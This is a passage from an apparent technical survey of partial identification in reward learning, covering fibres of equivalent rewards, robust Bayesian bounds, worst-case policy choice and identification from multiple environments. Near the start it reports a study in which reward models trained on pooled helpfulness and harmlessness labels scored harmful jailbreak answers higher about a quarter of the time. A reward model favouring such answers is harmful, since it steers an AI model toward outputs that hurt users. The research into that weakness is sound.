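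They then trained reward models on a public set of comparisons between chatbot answers. Half the labels favoured the more helpful answer and half the less harmful one, and the models weren't told which standard applied. To keep the prompts from revealing the standard, the researchers had another language model relabel half the data by the opposite standard. The conflict is between two standards rather than two groups of people, but the mathematics is the same. They tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

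| Labels used in training | Jailbreaks where the harmful answer got the higher reward | Accuracy at picking the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

For a quarter of the jailbreaks, the pooled model rated the harmful answer higher, presumably because such answers were helpful enough to outweigh the votes against them.

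As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues gave each answer a distribution of rewards instead of a single number. One version uses the same normal formula as Fang and colleagues, and another spreads probability over ten possible rewards. In the normal version, differences between answers accounted for 89% of the variation in rewards after training on helpfulness labels and 77% after training on harmlessness labels, but only 53% after training on both, so it did detect the conflict in the pooled labels. Scoring each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution, which penalises answers that people disagree about, reduced the jailbreak figure to 20.3% for the normal version and 13.4% for the ten-reward version. Accuracy on helpfulness was about 66% for both.

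These results are useful, but they don't contradict the impossibility theorems. The method can estimate a spread because it assumes a form for each answer's reward distribution and treats the rewards of different answers as independent. In Fishburn's example, the unknown is which tastes occur together, and a model that assumes independence can't be used to infer that.

Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys to test how often the choice of alternatives would affect the ranking of real opinions. They estimated the rewards of different groups from their answers and computed Borda counts. For 306 questions, or 20%, changing how often each option appeared as an alternative could change the ranking, and for 136 it could change the top option. In half of the 306 cases, a shift of less than 0.23 in total variation distance from equal frequencies was enough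 to change the ranking. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. With equal frequencies, the Borda count ranked the third of the four answers highest, although it was only the second or third choice of Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned to neither party. The average reward was highest for the fourth answer, "not at all likely". Both rankings depend on estimated rewards, so they illustrate how the two methods can disagree but don't establish which answer people would be happiest with.

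The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, on votes from three simulated types of people, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. Because the rewards were simulated, the true average reward was known. With anonymous votes, a standard reward model still agreed with this average in 89.6% of test comparisons, and direct preference optimisation agreed in 67.4%. Training instead on labels that all three types agreed on raised these figures to 93.9% and 71.7%. The improvement came from knowing which type had cast each vote, which anonymous data do not record.

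## Which conclusions hold whatever the prior?

Infinitely many reward distributions fit the choices in the original running example, but all of them give some of the same predictions. For example, if the researcher adds 2 units of money to good 2, about 16% of people will still take good 1. The researcher doesn't need a prior to get this figure. But the share of people with θ1 above zero could be anything from 0 to 100%.

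### Quantities that are constant on fibres

Let h be any function of the reward parameters θ, such as θ1 or the choice a person would make in a new situation. The function h is constant on fibres if it has the same value for any two θ that produce the same behaviour. The distribution of h(θ) is the same under every reward distribution consistent with the data, for all possible data, exactly when h is constant on fibres.

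The proof has two halves. Suppose first that h is constant on fibres. A person's behaviour then determines the value of h, so we can write h(θ) = g(Q(θ)) for some function g. Under any consistent distribution P, the behaviour Q(θ) has the distribution P_obs, and therefore

P(h(θ) is in C) = P_obs(g(y) is in C) for every set C of values.

The right-hand side doesn't depend on which consistent P we chose. Now suppose instead that θ and θ′ produce the same behaviour y but h(θ) and h(θ′) differ. If everyone in the data shows behaviour y, the data fit a population in which everyone has θ and also one in which everyone has θ′, but h has different values in the two.

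For one particular data set, rather than all possible data, h has to be constant only on the fibres where there are people, because a fibre with nobody on it creates no ambiguity.

Suppose a person with parameters θ shows behaviour Q(θ) in the observed setting and would show behaviour Q′(θ) in a new one. The researcher can predict the new distribution of behaviour without a prior exactly when all values of θ that give the same behaviour under Q also give the same behaviour under Q′. If the setting stays the same, Q′ equals Q and the condition holds, so a model with badly wrong rewards can keep predicting behaviour perfectly until the setting changes.

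Predictions about some changes also hold whatever the prior. In the running example, the researcher can predict the effect of new sums of money, but not what people will do if a planner withdraws good 2.

For a soft-optimal agent, every reward on its fibre predicts the same response to a known change in payments, but the predictions may differ when the transitions change. Any two rewards on the fibre differ by a potential. Adding the same bonus to both leaves that difference unchanged, so the two new rewards also give the same policy. In the two-state example, suppose someone pays the agent 1 each time it presses "stay". With λ = 1 in units of the payment, the chance that it stays rises from 50% to 73% under every reward on the fibre. But when the switch breaks, the transitions change, and different rewards on the fibre predict very different behaviour.

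### Which tasks tolerate which data

Skalse and colleagues use the same condition to determine which tasks each data source is good enough for. They treat a data source as a function f of the true reward and the result of a task as another function, g. The task tolerates the ambiguity of the data if f(R1) = f(R2) always implies g(R1) = g(R2), that is, if g is constant on the fibres of f. Their theorems give the following results for tasks in the environment where the researcher collected the data, ignoring states the agent can never reach.

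| What the researcher knows exactly | Enough to find a best policy? | Enough to predict a soft-optimal agent? |
|---|---|---|
| The policy of an optimal agent that uses all its best actions | Yes | No |
| The policy of a soft-optimal agent | Yes | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectories from the starting states | Yes | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of the same trajectories | Not always | No |

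Most kinds of data are enough to find a best policy, because doing so requires little information about the reward. Error-free comparisons are the exception, because they reveal only the order of the trajectories. Suppose one action always leads to the middle of three trajectories, and another leads to the best or the worst with equal probability. If the total rewards are 10, 8 and 0, the first action is better. If they are 10, 3 and 0, the second is better. The order is the same in both cases, so error-free comparisons can't determine which action is better.

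Ambiguity also carries over to anything a researcher computes from an ambiguous result. In the two-state example, noisy comparisons of fragments can determine every reward. But if a researcher uses them to compute a soft-optimal policy and keeps only the policy, she can't recover how much better it is to start in state 1 than in state 2.

This matching assumes the behaviour model and unlimited data, and it gives only a yes or a no. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) object in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that a "no" covers both trivial and disastrous losses, and they want to know how large the loss could be.

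### Bounds for everything else

When h varies along the fibres, the data may still limit its average. Let L(y) and U(y) be the lowest and highest values of h on the fibre for y. Among people with behaviour y, the average of h must lie between L(y) and U(y), whatever the conditional distribution on the fibre. Averaging over the observed behaviours gives

∫ L(y) dP_obs(y) ≤ E[h(θ)] ≤ ∫ U(y) dP_obs(y).

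No narrower interval would hold for every consistent distribution. We reach the left end by putting everyone at the lowest point of their fibre, the right end by putting everyone at the highest, and any value in between by mixing the two populations. (If a fibre has no lowest or highest point, we can still get as close to the end as we like.)

To bound the share of people whose θ lies in a set A, let h be 1 inside A and 0 outside. Then L(y) is 1 only if the whole fibre lies inside A, and U(y) is 1 if any part of it does. So the share is at least the observed probability of the fibres that lie entirely inside A, and at most the observed probability of those that lie at least partly inside it. In the example with four types, this gives the earlier range of 30% to 80% for θ1 = 1. In the original running example, every fibre is a line that crosses from negative to positive θ1, so the share with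 θ1 above zero could be anything from 0% to 100%.

The bounds become useful once the parameters have limits. Suppose θ1 and θ2 both lie between 0 and 1, and the observed y = θ1 − θ2 is uniform between −1 and 1. Since θ2 = θ1 − y must also lie between 0 and 1, a person's θ1 is at least max(0, y) and at most min(1, 1 + y). The lower limit is 0 for the half of the population with negative y, and averages 0.5 for the other half, so it averages 0.25 overall. The upper limit averages 0.5 for people with negative y and is 1 for the rest, so it averages 0.75 overall. The mean of θ1 can therefore be anything from 0.25 to 0.75.

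The table compares the bounds for several quantities with the single answer from the data-consistent update of a uniform prior over the square.

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of θ1 − θ2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of θ1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Mean of θ1 among people who prefer good 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Share of people with θ1 above 0.2 | 40% | 90% | 73% |
| Median of θ1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

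The quantity in the first row is identified because it is the same for all rewards that produce the same behaviour. The data don't narrow the range of the median, in the last row, at all. In the population with the lowest values, half the people have θ1 = 0, so the median is 0. In the population with the highest values, half have θ1 = 1, so the median is 1. A researcher who reports the mean will therefore appear to know more about the population than one who reports the median, although both have the same data.

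### Robust Bayesian inference

So far the researcher has known the distribution of behaviour exactly. With a finite sample she is uncertain about that too, and a prior is a reasonable way to handle this uncertainty because more data will correct the prior. Giacomini and Kitagawa therefore keep a single prior over distributions of behaviour. Data cannot revise the conditional distribution on the fibres, so they allow every possible one. They update each resulting prior with Bayes' rule and report the range of answers.

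The calculation needs only the posterior for behaviour. In the example with four types, suppose that 200 of 1,000 people have y = −1, 500 have y = 0 and 300 have y = 1. The researcher draws possible population shares from her posterior. In each draw, the share with θ1 = 1 must lie between the share with y = 1 and the combined share with y = 0 or 1. The lower bounds average about 30% and the upper bounds about 80%, so her posterior mean for the share with θ1 = 1 could be anywhere in that range, depending on the part of her prior that the data cannot revise.

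A claim's lowest probability under any prior in the set is how often the whole interval satisfies it, and its highest is how often at least part of the interval does. The probability that more than a quarter of people have θ1 = 1 is above 99.9% under every prior in the set, but the probability that more than half do ranges from practically 0 to practically 1.

She can also report a robust credible region, the shortest interval with at least, say, 95% probability under all these priors. Here it runs from about 27% to 82%. Unlike an ordinary credible interval, it approaches the identified set from outside as the sample grows. Giacomini and Kitagawa prove that, under suitable conditions, the region also covers the true identified set in about 95% of large samples, so it should also work as a frequentist confidence region.

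If the identified set has gaps, the range of posterior means includes the values in those gaps. In the room temperature example, a person who would pay exactly 1 has θ = 1 or θ = −1. Depending on the prior, the posterior mean can be anything from −1 to 1, even though θ cannot be 0.

Giacomini and Kitagawa recommend reporting these results alongside an ordinary posterior, so that readers can see how much of the posterior's precision comes from the prior. Their measure is the fraction by which the ordinary credible interval is shorter than the robust region. For the Dirichlet priors used earlier, with unlimited data, this is about 5% for α = 1 and nearly 60% for α = 10. In all their models of monetary policy, the ordinary interval was 20 to 40% shorter. In one of them, the usual prior implied that higher interest rates reduce output at some horizons, but some of the priors considered gave that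 claim a very low probability. Adding two assumptions that certain effects are zero made the robust results informative about the direction of the effect on output, but the direction they favoured depended on which two assumptions were added.

### A prior on choice probabilities alone

A researcher can also leave θ out of the prior entirely. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (Tamer and Walker, 2026) puts a prior only on the probabilities of the observable choices, given people's circumstances. For each posterior draw of those probabilities, it computes the set of parameters compatible with them, which gives a posterior for the whole identified set. In a model with a finite number of possible behaviours, such as the example with four types, this is the same calculation as before. The paper's contribution is to let the choice probabilities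 vary smoothly with continuous circumstances, such as income or price. Researchers have often sorted people into a few coarse groups instead, which discards information.

They prove that, under suitable conditions, the posterior concentrates on the true identified set as the sample grows. The prior's influence fades here because the identified set depends only on what can be learned from the data. The researcher still doesn't learn where in the set the true parameters lie.

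In Tamer and Walker's simulation, people choose for or against an option in two periods, and choosing it once makes them more likely to choose it again. The unknown parameters are this habit effect and a trend over time. Tamer and Walker assume that the random influences on a person's choices have the same distribution in both periods, but they don't assume what that distribution is. The choice probabilities then restrict the parameters through 18 inequalities for each set of circumstances. Under one of them, if people in given circumstances are at least as likely to choose the option in the second period as in the first, then the sum of the trend, the change in circumstances and the absolute size of the habit effect can't be negative. In 200 simulated data sets at each sample size, the posterior came closer to the true identified set as the number of people increased from 100 to 2,000.

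Sometimes no parameters satisfy all the inequalities. Tamer and Walker use the posterior probability of this outcome to test the model. If it is high, something in the behaviour model is probably wrong. The researcher can then report the parameters that violate the inequalities least, but Tamer and Walker take no position on whether she should.

### Choosing for the worst case

When only a range of possible values is known, Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In their framework, each piece of evidence rules out some rewards, and a loss function measures how bad it would be to choose option x if the true reward were r. For each x, they find the largest loss over the remaining rewards, then pick the x for which this is smallest. They call this smallest value the "uninformativeness" of the evidence for the task. Their other work averages over the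 fibre, which requires a prior, but this method assumes only that the true reward is among those that remain.

Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, does this for one task, estimating how much more total reward a person would get from policy 1 than from policy 2. The evidence can include demonstrations known to be within some margin of the best policy, and error-free comparisons of trajectories or policies. If the researcher knew a soft-optimal agent's policy and noise level exactly, the difference in total reward would be identified in the same environment, because potential shaping doesn't affect it. But Rob-ReL's evidence gives only inequalities, so it leaves a range of possible differences.

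The difference in total reward between policy 1 and policy 2 is a weighted sum of the rewards for each action in each state. Each weight is how much more often policy 1 takes that action in that state than policy 2 does. The rewards that satisfy all the inequalities form a convex set, so standard methods can find the largest and smallest possible differences.

1. Estimate from recorded trajectories how often each policy takes each action in each state, and explore the environments of the demonstrations to estimate their transition probabilities.
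2. Find the smallest possible difference, m, by repeatedly adjusting the reward to lower the difference while raising the penalty on any inequality that the reward violates.
3. Find the largest possible difference, M, in the same way.
4. Return the midpoint, (m + M)/2, and the worst-case error, (M − m)/2.

The midpoint between m and M is the best choice because the worst-case error of an estimate x is the larger of M − x and x − m, which is smallest when the two are equal. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the data and computing time needed for a given accuracy grow only polynomially with the size of the problem, provided that at least one reward satisfies every inequality by some margin.

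One example of the method uses a simulated three-lane road with balls, squares and triangles lying on it. Alice values the three items at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, but the algorithm, Rob-ReL, isn't given these values. It has to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left over five steps, and the true answer is 0.39. Six pieces of evidence narrowed the answer to between −0.62 and 1.02, so Rob-ReL returned the midpoint, 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82. Picking an arbitrary reward consistent with the evidence could have given an error as large as 1.64.

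Choosing the midpoint would halve the worst-case error for any range. The range here includes zero, so the evidence didn't establish which policy Alice prefers. The experiment used the exact policies and transition probabilities, so it illustrates the idea but doesn't test how well the algorithm works with limited data.

A planner's decision can depend on whether she wants to avoid the worst possible result or minimise her largest possible regret, which is the gap between her result and the best she could have achieved. In the example with θ1 and θ2 between 0 and 1, suppose she can withdraw good 2 and sell good 1 at a price of 0.2. The share of people who would buy it is between 40% and 90%, and the plan breaks even at 60%. If she wants to avoid the worst result, she should drop the plan, because it could fall 20 points short of breaking even. But her regret could reach 30 points if she drops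 the plan and only 20 if she goes ahead, so she should go ahead if she wants to minimise her largest regret.

*Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) uses a regret rule of this kind with Giacomini and Kitagawa's set of priors, so the choice of policy doesn't depend on any single version of the part of the prior that the data can't revise.

### Are the bounds too wide to be useful?

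Allowing every prior can also misrepresent what a researcher believes. In the example above, the mean of θ1 is 0.25 only if everyone finds at least one of the two goods worthless, and 0.75 only if everyone values at least one of them at the maximum. Few researchers would find either population plausible. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019) argue in *Estimation under Ambiguity* that using a single exact prior usually overstates what a researcher knows, while allowing every prior usually understates it.

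Giacomini and colleagues suggest starting from a benchmark prior on the fibres and allowing every prior within a certain Kullback–Leibler divergence of it. In the example with four types, the benchmark might divide the middle group evenly between people who value both goods and people who value neither. A maximum divergence of 0.02 allows splits from 40–60 to 60–40, and the share with θ1 = 1 then lies between 50% and 60%, compared with 30% to 80% when all priors are allowed. The researcher has to choose the maximum herself, and data on y can't show whether she chose well. They advise basing it on the range of averages she finds plausible for some quantity she knows about.

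In the example about going to college, economists usually assume that nobody does the opposite of what they are encouraged to do. Without this assumption, the effect could generally have any size. Liao takes a different middle course, keeping a single belief about how many people do the opposite and letting everything else vary, which can narrow the range again.

Worst-case reasoning can also be more cautious than the researcher's own beliefs justify. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* gives an example in which a policy's effect on the people in a study is equally likely to be −2 or 2. The effect on the target population differs from the effect in the study by at most 1, and the decision-maker believes that the target effect is zero on average. Before the study, approving the policy whatever the result has an expected effect of zero under every prior she considers, the same as always rejecting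 it. Now suppose the study measures the effect on its participants perfectly, and she works out the worst case separately for each result. The worst effect on the target population is −3 after a result of −2, and 1 after a result of 2. These average −1, so approval now looks worse than rejection. But none of her priors combines −3 with 1, because they all give an average of zero.

The paper concludes that choosing for the worst case after seeing the data makes sense only if the set of priors lets beliefs about each fibre vary independently. Giacomini and Kitagawa's set meets this condition, but a set with an extra restriction across fibres may not.

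Giacomini and Kitagawa accept that their ranges may be too wide to support a recommendation, but don't see this as a fault in the method. A wide range shows how much the data leave open, and may lead the researcher to look for better evidence or more credible assumptions. Lazzati and Metelli similarly admit that even the best choice may have an unacceptable worst case, and that one then has to collect more evidence or settle for a weaker guarantee.

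This reply is convincing against anyone who prefers a single prior just because it gives a narrower answer. But the width also depends on the limits set for θ1 and θ2. If they could range from 0 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1, the same choices would put the mean of θ1 between 0.25 and 1.75. The bounds hold for every prior within the chosen limits and under the chosen behaviour model, and the researcher has to defend both.

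The bounds are not always wide. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) applies the robust method to the oil market. For the effects of a disruption to oil supply, the robust intervals were similar to the ordinary ones, so the part of the prior that data cannot revise had little influence.

Even a wide range may be enough for a particular decision. If the planner's scheme needed 35% of people to buy good 1 to break even, she could go ahead under any prior, because at least 40% would buy it. If it needed 60%, she could also go ahead based on the uniform prior's estimate of 73%, but only because of how that prior spreads people along the fibres.

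## Which further observations narrow the set of fitting distributions?

If the range is too wide for a decision, the researcher needs observations that vary along the fibres, because more evidence of the same kind won't narrow it. Suppose she already knows each person's behaviour Q(θ) and also observes Q′(θ). Each person's θ then lies in the intersection of a fibre of Q and a fibre of Q′. If Q′ is constant on the fibres of Q, that intersection is the whole fibre of Q, and she learns nothing new.

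In the running example, asking whether a person would take good 1 over nothing cuts their line in two. Finding the exact sum of money they would accept in place of good 1 reduces the line to a point.

### Linked and separate samples

It also matters whom the researcher observes. Suppose that in another town y = θ1 − θ2 has a standard normal distribution. She also finds the amount of money that each person values as highly as both goods together. If the two values add up, this amount is z = θ1 + θ2. Suppose that z also has a standard normal distribution. A person's y and z determine both of their values, since θ1 = (z + y)/2 and θ2 = (z − y)/2.

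If she measures y and z on the same people, she can work out each person's θ, and so the distribution of θ in the population. But if she measures y on some people and z on others, she doesn't know which values of y go with which values of z. The variance of θ1 is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between y and z, so it can be anything from 0 to 1. At ρ = 1, everyone has y = z, so good 2 is worth nothing to anybody and people differ only in how they value good 1. At ρ = −1, the reverse is true.

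The second sample narrowed the set of fitting distributions even without links. With y alone, the variance of θ1 had no upper limit. With both samples, θ1 and θ2 must be uncorrelated, with means of zero and variances that add up to 1.

Besides the correlation, the shape of the joint distribution of y and z is missing. If y and z are jointly normal, at most 16% of people have θ1 above 1. Without that assumption, the share can reach 32%. This happens if the same people have the top 32% of values of both y and z, and within that group the highest y is paired with the lowest z, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. The sum y + z is then at least 2 for everyone in the group.

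### Fitting several separate samples at once

Jiang and colleagues' iterative method is for separate samples, such as those from experiments run at different times, which leave no record of how the outputs vary together. The method updates on each set of outputs in turn and repeats the cycle. It assumes that a single distribution over θ produced all the data. Without that assumption, there might be no distribution that fits every sample. For example, if a third sample showed that θ1 had a variance of 2, no distribution could fit all three.

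The method converges to the fitting distribution closest to the prior, so the prior determines the relationship between y and z that the observed behaviour leaves open. For independent normal priors with mean 0, the result has a closed form.

| Prior variances of θ1 and θ2 | Correlation of y and z in the result | Variance of θ1 in the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
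| 0.01 and 1 | −0.98 | 0.01 |

All three results reproduce both samples exactly. If the data were linked, the ordinary data-consistent update would treat the pair (y, z) as one output, and each fibre would be a single point. Any prior that could predict the data would then give the same answer.

Jiang and colleagues tested their method on two parameters between 0 and 1, with a uniform prior and the outputs 2θ1 + θ2 and 2.5θ1 + 0.5θ2. The method stopped after 46 cycles, and the results had barely changed since the 20th. They also recommend it for some linked data, because a joint distribution of many outputs is hard to estimate from a limited sample. This is reasonable, but discarding the links allows more distributions to fit, so the choice among them depends more on the prior.

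### One agent in two environments

A single agent's observations are linked automatically, provided that its rewards don't change. If a soft-optimal agent acts in two environments, its reward table must satisfy the formula for the fibre in both. With V₁ and V₂ for the two value functions, and subscripts for the two policies, discount factors and expectations, this gives

λ log π₁(a|s) + V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(s')] = λ log π₂(a|s) + V₂(s) − γ₂E₂[V₂(s')]

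for every state and action. There are |S||A| equations for 2|S| unknown values. They can never fix everything, because adding a constant to all the rewards changes neither policy. Cao and colleagues proved that if the two environments are different enough, this constant is all that remains unknown, unless no reward fits both policies. A difference in the transitions can be enough, and so can a difference in the discount factor alone.

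They stated "different enough" as a condition on all possible value functions, which is awkward to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned it into a calculation in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The coefficients of V₁ and V₂ in these equations form a matrix with |S||A| rows and 2|S| columns, and the reward is identified up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1.

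In the two-state example, the working switch and the broken switch pass this test, with a rank of 3. The agent presses the broken switch with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−0.9D)), where D = V(1) − V(2) is the difference that the original behaviour did not determine. The researcher can therefore compute D = log(p/(1 − p))/0.9, and then the rewards.

She could also leave the switch working and lower the agent's discount factor, for instance by adding a chance that the task ends after each step. If the discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the agent switches in state 1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.4D)), which is still 50% when D = 0 but is 98% when D = 10.

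A small change identifies the reward in theory but may be useless in practice. Suppose the switch fails 1% of the time and D = 1. The agent then presses it in state 1 with a probability of about 50.12%, and the researcher would need to watch more than half a million decisions to distinguish this from indifference. With a completely broken switch, the probability is 71% and a few dozen decisions would be enough. Cao and colleagues warn that the equations need to be well conditioned, so that small errors in the estimated policies don't become large errors in the rewards.

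In some cases, no number of environments is enough to identify an agent's reward, even up to a constant. Rolland and colleagues consider variables that change regardless of what the agent does, such as the weather. If an agent can't do anything about rain, it acts the same whether it hates rain or doesn't mind it. This ambiguity does no harm as long as the weather remains out of the agent's control. Rolland and colleagues also give a condition under which any reward that fits two environments leads to the best policy in a third, even if the reward isn't identified.

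These theorems are about one reward function. A researcher who watches some people with the working switch and others with the broken one may have separate samples again, because the people may differ in their rewards.

### Choosing what to observe

A researcher who can design the environments needs surprisingly few of them. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) consider an agent that makes no mistakes and whose rewards depend only on the state. They distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. The first, which they call representational, exists because multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant changes no choice in any environment, and they see no reason to remove it. The rest is experimental, meaning a suitable experiment can remove it.

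In their method, the researcher first lets the agent choose between staying in one state forever and moving to another. She can pair off all the states and test every pair in a single environment, so a knockout tournament soon finds the best and worst states. Then, in every other state, she offers the agent a choice between staying and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. She adjusts α until the agent is indifferent, which gives that state's reward on a scale from worst to best. Because a single environment can include the gambles for all the states, measuring 100 states to a precision of 0.01 takes only about 20 environments.

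Few experimenters have such power, so Amin and Singh also consider someone who can only add walls to a maze. In their example, an agent always walks to location x. It may value only x, or it may also value location y, but less. A wall that makes the route to x long enough shows which is true. In one of their mazes, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. For the next maze, they look for the one certain to rule out the largest volume of the remaining rewards. Measuring volume requires a prior, but a poor prior here only wastes experiments, because the agent's choices determine which rewards are ruled out.

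Their simulations used a 10 by 10 grid with one location worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. With one maze, even the best of 1,300 combinations of maze and settings had an error above 5 for at least one location. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends the idea to soft-optimal agents and a fixed list of environments. The method first tries each environment to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the one expected to give the most new information. To learn an equally transferable reward, it needed as few as a fifth as many demonstrations as the alternatives.

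The researcher can also vary the kind of evidence or who supplies it. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) finds that, with unlimited data, comparisons restrict the reward more than the other kinds of feedback it considers. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) combine several imperfect demonstrators, each known to be within some margin of the best policy. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of possible rewards, and the paper works out exactly when the set shrinks.

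### Agents who respond to one another

In a game, the other players are part of an agent's environment, so a researcher who plays can vary that environment by changing her own behaviour. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* studies a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who responds to it soft-optimally. Suppose a ranger patrols either the north or the south of a park, and a poacher who knows how often she patrols each area decides where to hunt. Hunting in the north is worth d more to the poacher than hunting in the south when the ranger is in the south, and d less when she is in the north.

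If the ranger divides her time equally between north and south, d affects both of the poacher's choices equally. He goes north half the time whatever d is, so she can't learn d however long she watches. But if she spends 80% of her time in the north and the noise level is 1, the poacher goes there with probability 1/(1 + exp(0.6d)), which is 35% for d = 1 and 0.2% for d = 10.

The paper proves that in some games, no fixed policy lets the leader learn enough to choose well later, even with unlimited data. If she keeps changing her policy to learn more, her loss from not knowing the follower's rewards can shrink in proportion to 1/√K after K rounds, apart from logarithmic factors. No method can improve on that rate in the hardest games.

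A researcher can also separate what an agent wants for itself from what it wants for others by observing it in different groups. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, assume that each agent adds to its own reward some multiple of the average reward of the others in its group. From one group, the researcher can't recover the agents' own rewards, even if she knows these multiples. If she observes every agent in two groups, and the groups satisfy a rank condition like that of Rolland and colleagues, she can recover those rewards up to a constant. In a two-player game, observing three agents in all three possible pairs may be enough. But this relies on each agent being equally altruistic towards everyone, which would be a strong assumption about people.

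### Tastes for attributes

Linked data may be hard to get for a large population, so economists often use variation in the options instead. Suppose a phone with x extra hours of battery life is worth θ1 + θ2x to a person, where θ1 is the value of the basic phone and θ2 the value of an extra hour. The researcher offers each person a phone with a randomly chosen x and learns what it is worth to them. Each x gives her the distribution of a different weighted sum of θ1 and θ2. If x could take any value, these separate samples would determine the joint distribution of θ1 and θ2 by the Cramér–Wold theorem, as they did for lotteries, even though each person answers only once.

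Real products don't vary that much. To see what limited variation costs, take the variance of the valuations at x, which is

Var(θ1) + 2x Cov(θ1, θ2) + x² Var(θ2).

Three values of x are enough to find the three unknowns. Skewness involves four unknowns and needs four values of x, and each higher moment needs one more. Any finite number of phones therefore determines only some of the moments of the distribution.

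Gaillac and Gautier (2021), in *Nonparametric Classes for Identification in Random Coefficients Models*, show how assumptions about tastes can make up for missing variation. If the moments of the joint distribution determine it, as they do for normal distributions and for any distribution with a limited range, then infinitely many values of x are enough to identify it, even if they all lie in a short interval. If x takes only finitely many values, this assumption isn't enough, but under the stronger assumption that θ1 and θ2 are independent, two values of x can identify both distributions.

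That last assumption, independence, greatly narrows the set of fitting distributions. Suppose there are only two phones, with x = 0 and x = 1, and the valuations have a variance of 4 for the first and 5 for the second. If θ1 and θ2 are independent, the variance of θ2 must be 1. Without that assumption, it can be anything from about 0.06 to 17.9. Independence is doubtful here, since richer people may pay more for both the phone and the battery.

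Sales data show only who bought the phone, not what it was worth to them. Suppose a person with taste θ for some attribute buys with probability σ(c + θx), where σ is the logistic function from before and c is known. The k-th derivative of the share of buyers at x = 0 is then

σ⁽ᵏ⁾(c) E[θᵏ],

where σ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th derivative of σ. As long as σ⁽ᵏ⁾(c) isn't zero, small changes in the attribute reveal the k-th moment of θ. The slope of the sales curve gives the average taste, its curvature gives the average of θ², and so on.

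Jeremy Fox, Kyoo il Kim, Stephen Ryan and Patrick Bajari proved in 2012 that variation in attributes identifies the distribution of tastes in logit models of this kind. This is consistent with Fishburn's example, where the options had no attributes to vary. In *Identification of Random Coefficient Latent Utility Models* (2020), Allen and Rehbeck point out that the 2012 result doesn't need attributes with extreme values but does assume that the distribution of the random shocks is known. They show how to recover the moments of tastes without knowing that distribution, provided that tastes are independent of the shocks and the researcher fixes a scale. So the distribution of the shocks, which had to be assumed for a single agent, matters less here.

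### Identified but slow to learn

Identification assumes unlimited data, but in these models, distributions that unlimited data would distinguish can be hard to tell apart even with a large sample. Suppose c = 1 and that in one population, half the people have θ = 1 and half have θ = −1. In a second population, half have θ = 0, a quarter have θ = √2 and a quarter have θ = −√2. The share of people with a positive taste for the attribute is 50% in the first population and 25% in the second, but for any x between −1 and 1, the shares of buyers differ by at most 0.4 percentage points. Even at x = 1, where the difference is largest, a researcher would need the choices of about 50,000 people to tell the two populations apart with reasonable confidence.

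The populations are hard to distinguish because the randomness in each person's choices blurs the distribution of tastes. The blurring hardly affects the average taste, but it hides sharp features, such as the share of people above a cut-off. *Semiparametric Identification and Fisher Information* (Escanciano, 2016) shows that in many models with varying tastes, including this type of logit, the data carry zero Fisher information about such shares and about quantiles such as the median. So no well-behaved estimator of these quantities can achieve the usual rate, at which four times as much data halves the error.

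Escanciano calls such quantities irregularly identified and expects estimates of them to be unstable in practice. Enough data would eventually correct the prior for these quantities, but with samples of realistic size, the assumed shape of the distribution may still determine much of the answer.

### Rewards and noise levels from unlabelled trajectories

A long record of one individual links many choices to the same person, even if nobody knows what kind of individual it is. *TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) uses such records to separate differences in what individuals want from differences in how consistently they pursue it. Its model has K reward functions and H noise levels. Each trajectory comes from a soft-optimal agent with one of these rewards and one of these noise levels, and the researcher sees only the trajectories.

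They prove that the distribution of long enough trajectories determines K, H, the rewards, the noise levels and the share of each combination. The conditions are strict:

- The researcher knows the transition probabilities and the discount factor, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- Rewards are linear in known features. In each state a weighted average of the rewards for the different actions is zero, and the rewards have a fixed overall size.
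- The K rewards differ from one another, as do the H noise levels, and every combination occurs in the population.
- Trajectories have at least 2KH|S| − 1 steps, which is sufficient but may not be necessary.

The second condition picks one reward from each fibre, just as fixing one action's reward does in Rust's model. So the theorem shows that unlabelled trajectories can reveal how policies are distributed in a population, but it doesn't show how rewards are distributed along the fibres, because all the trajectories come from one environment.

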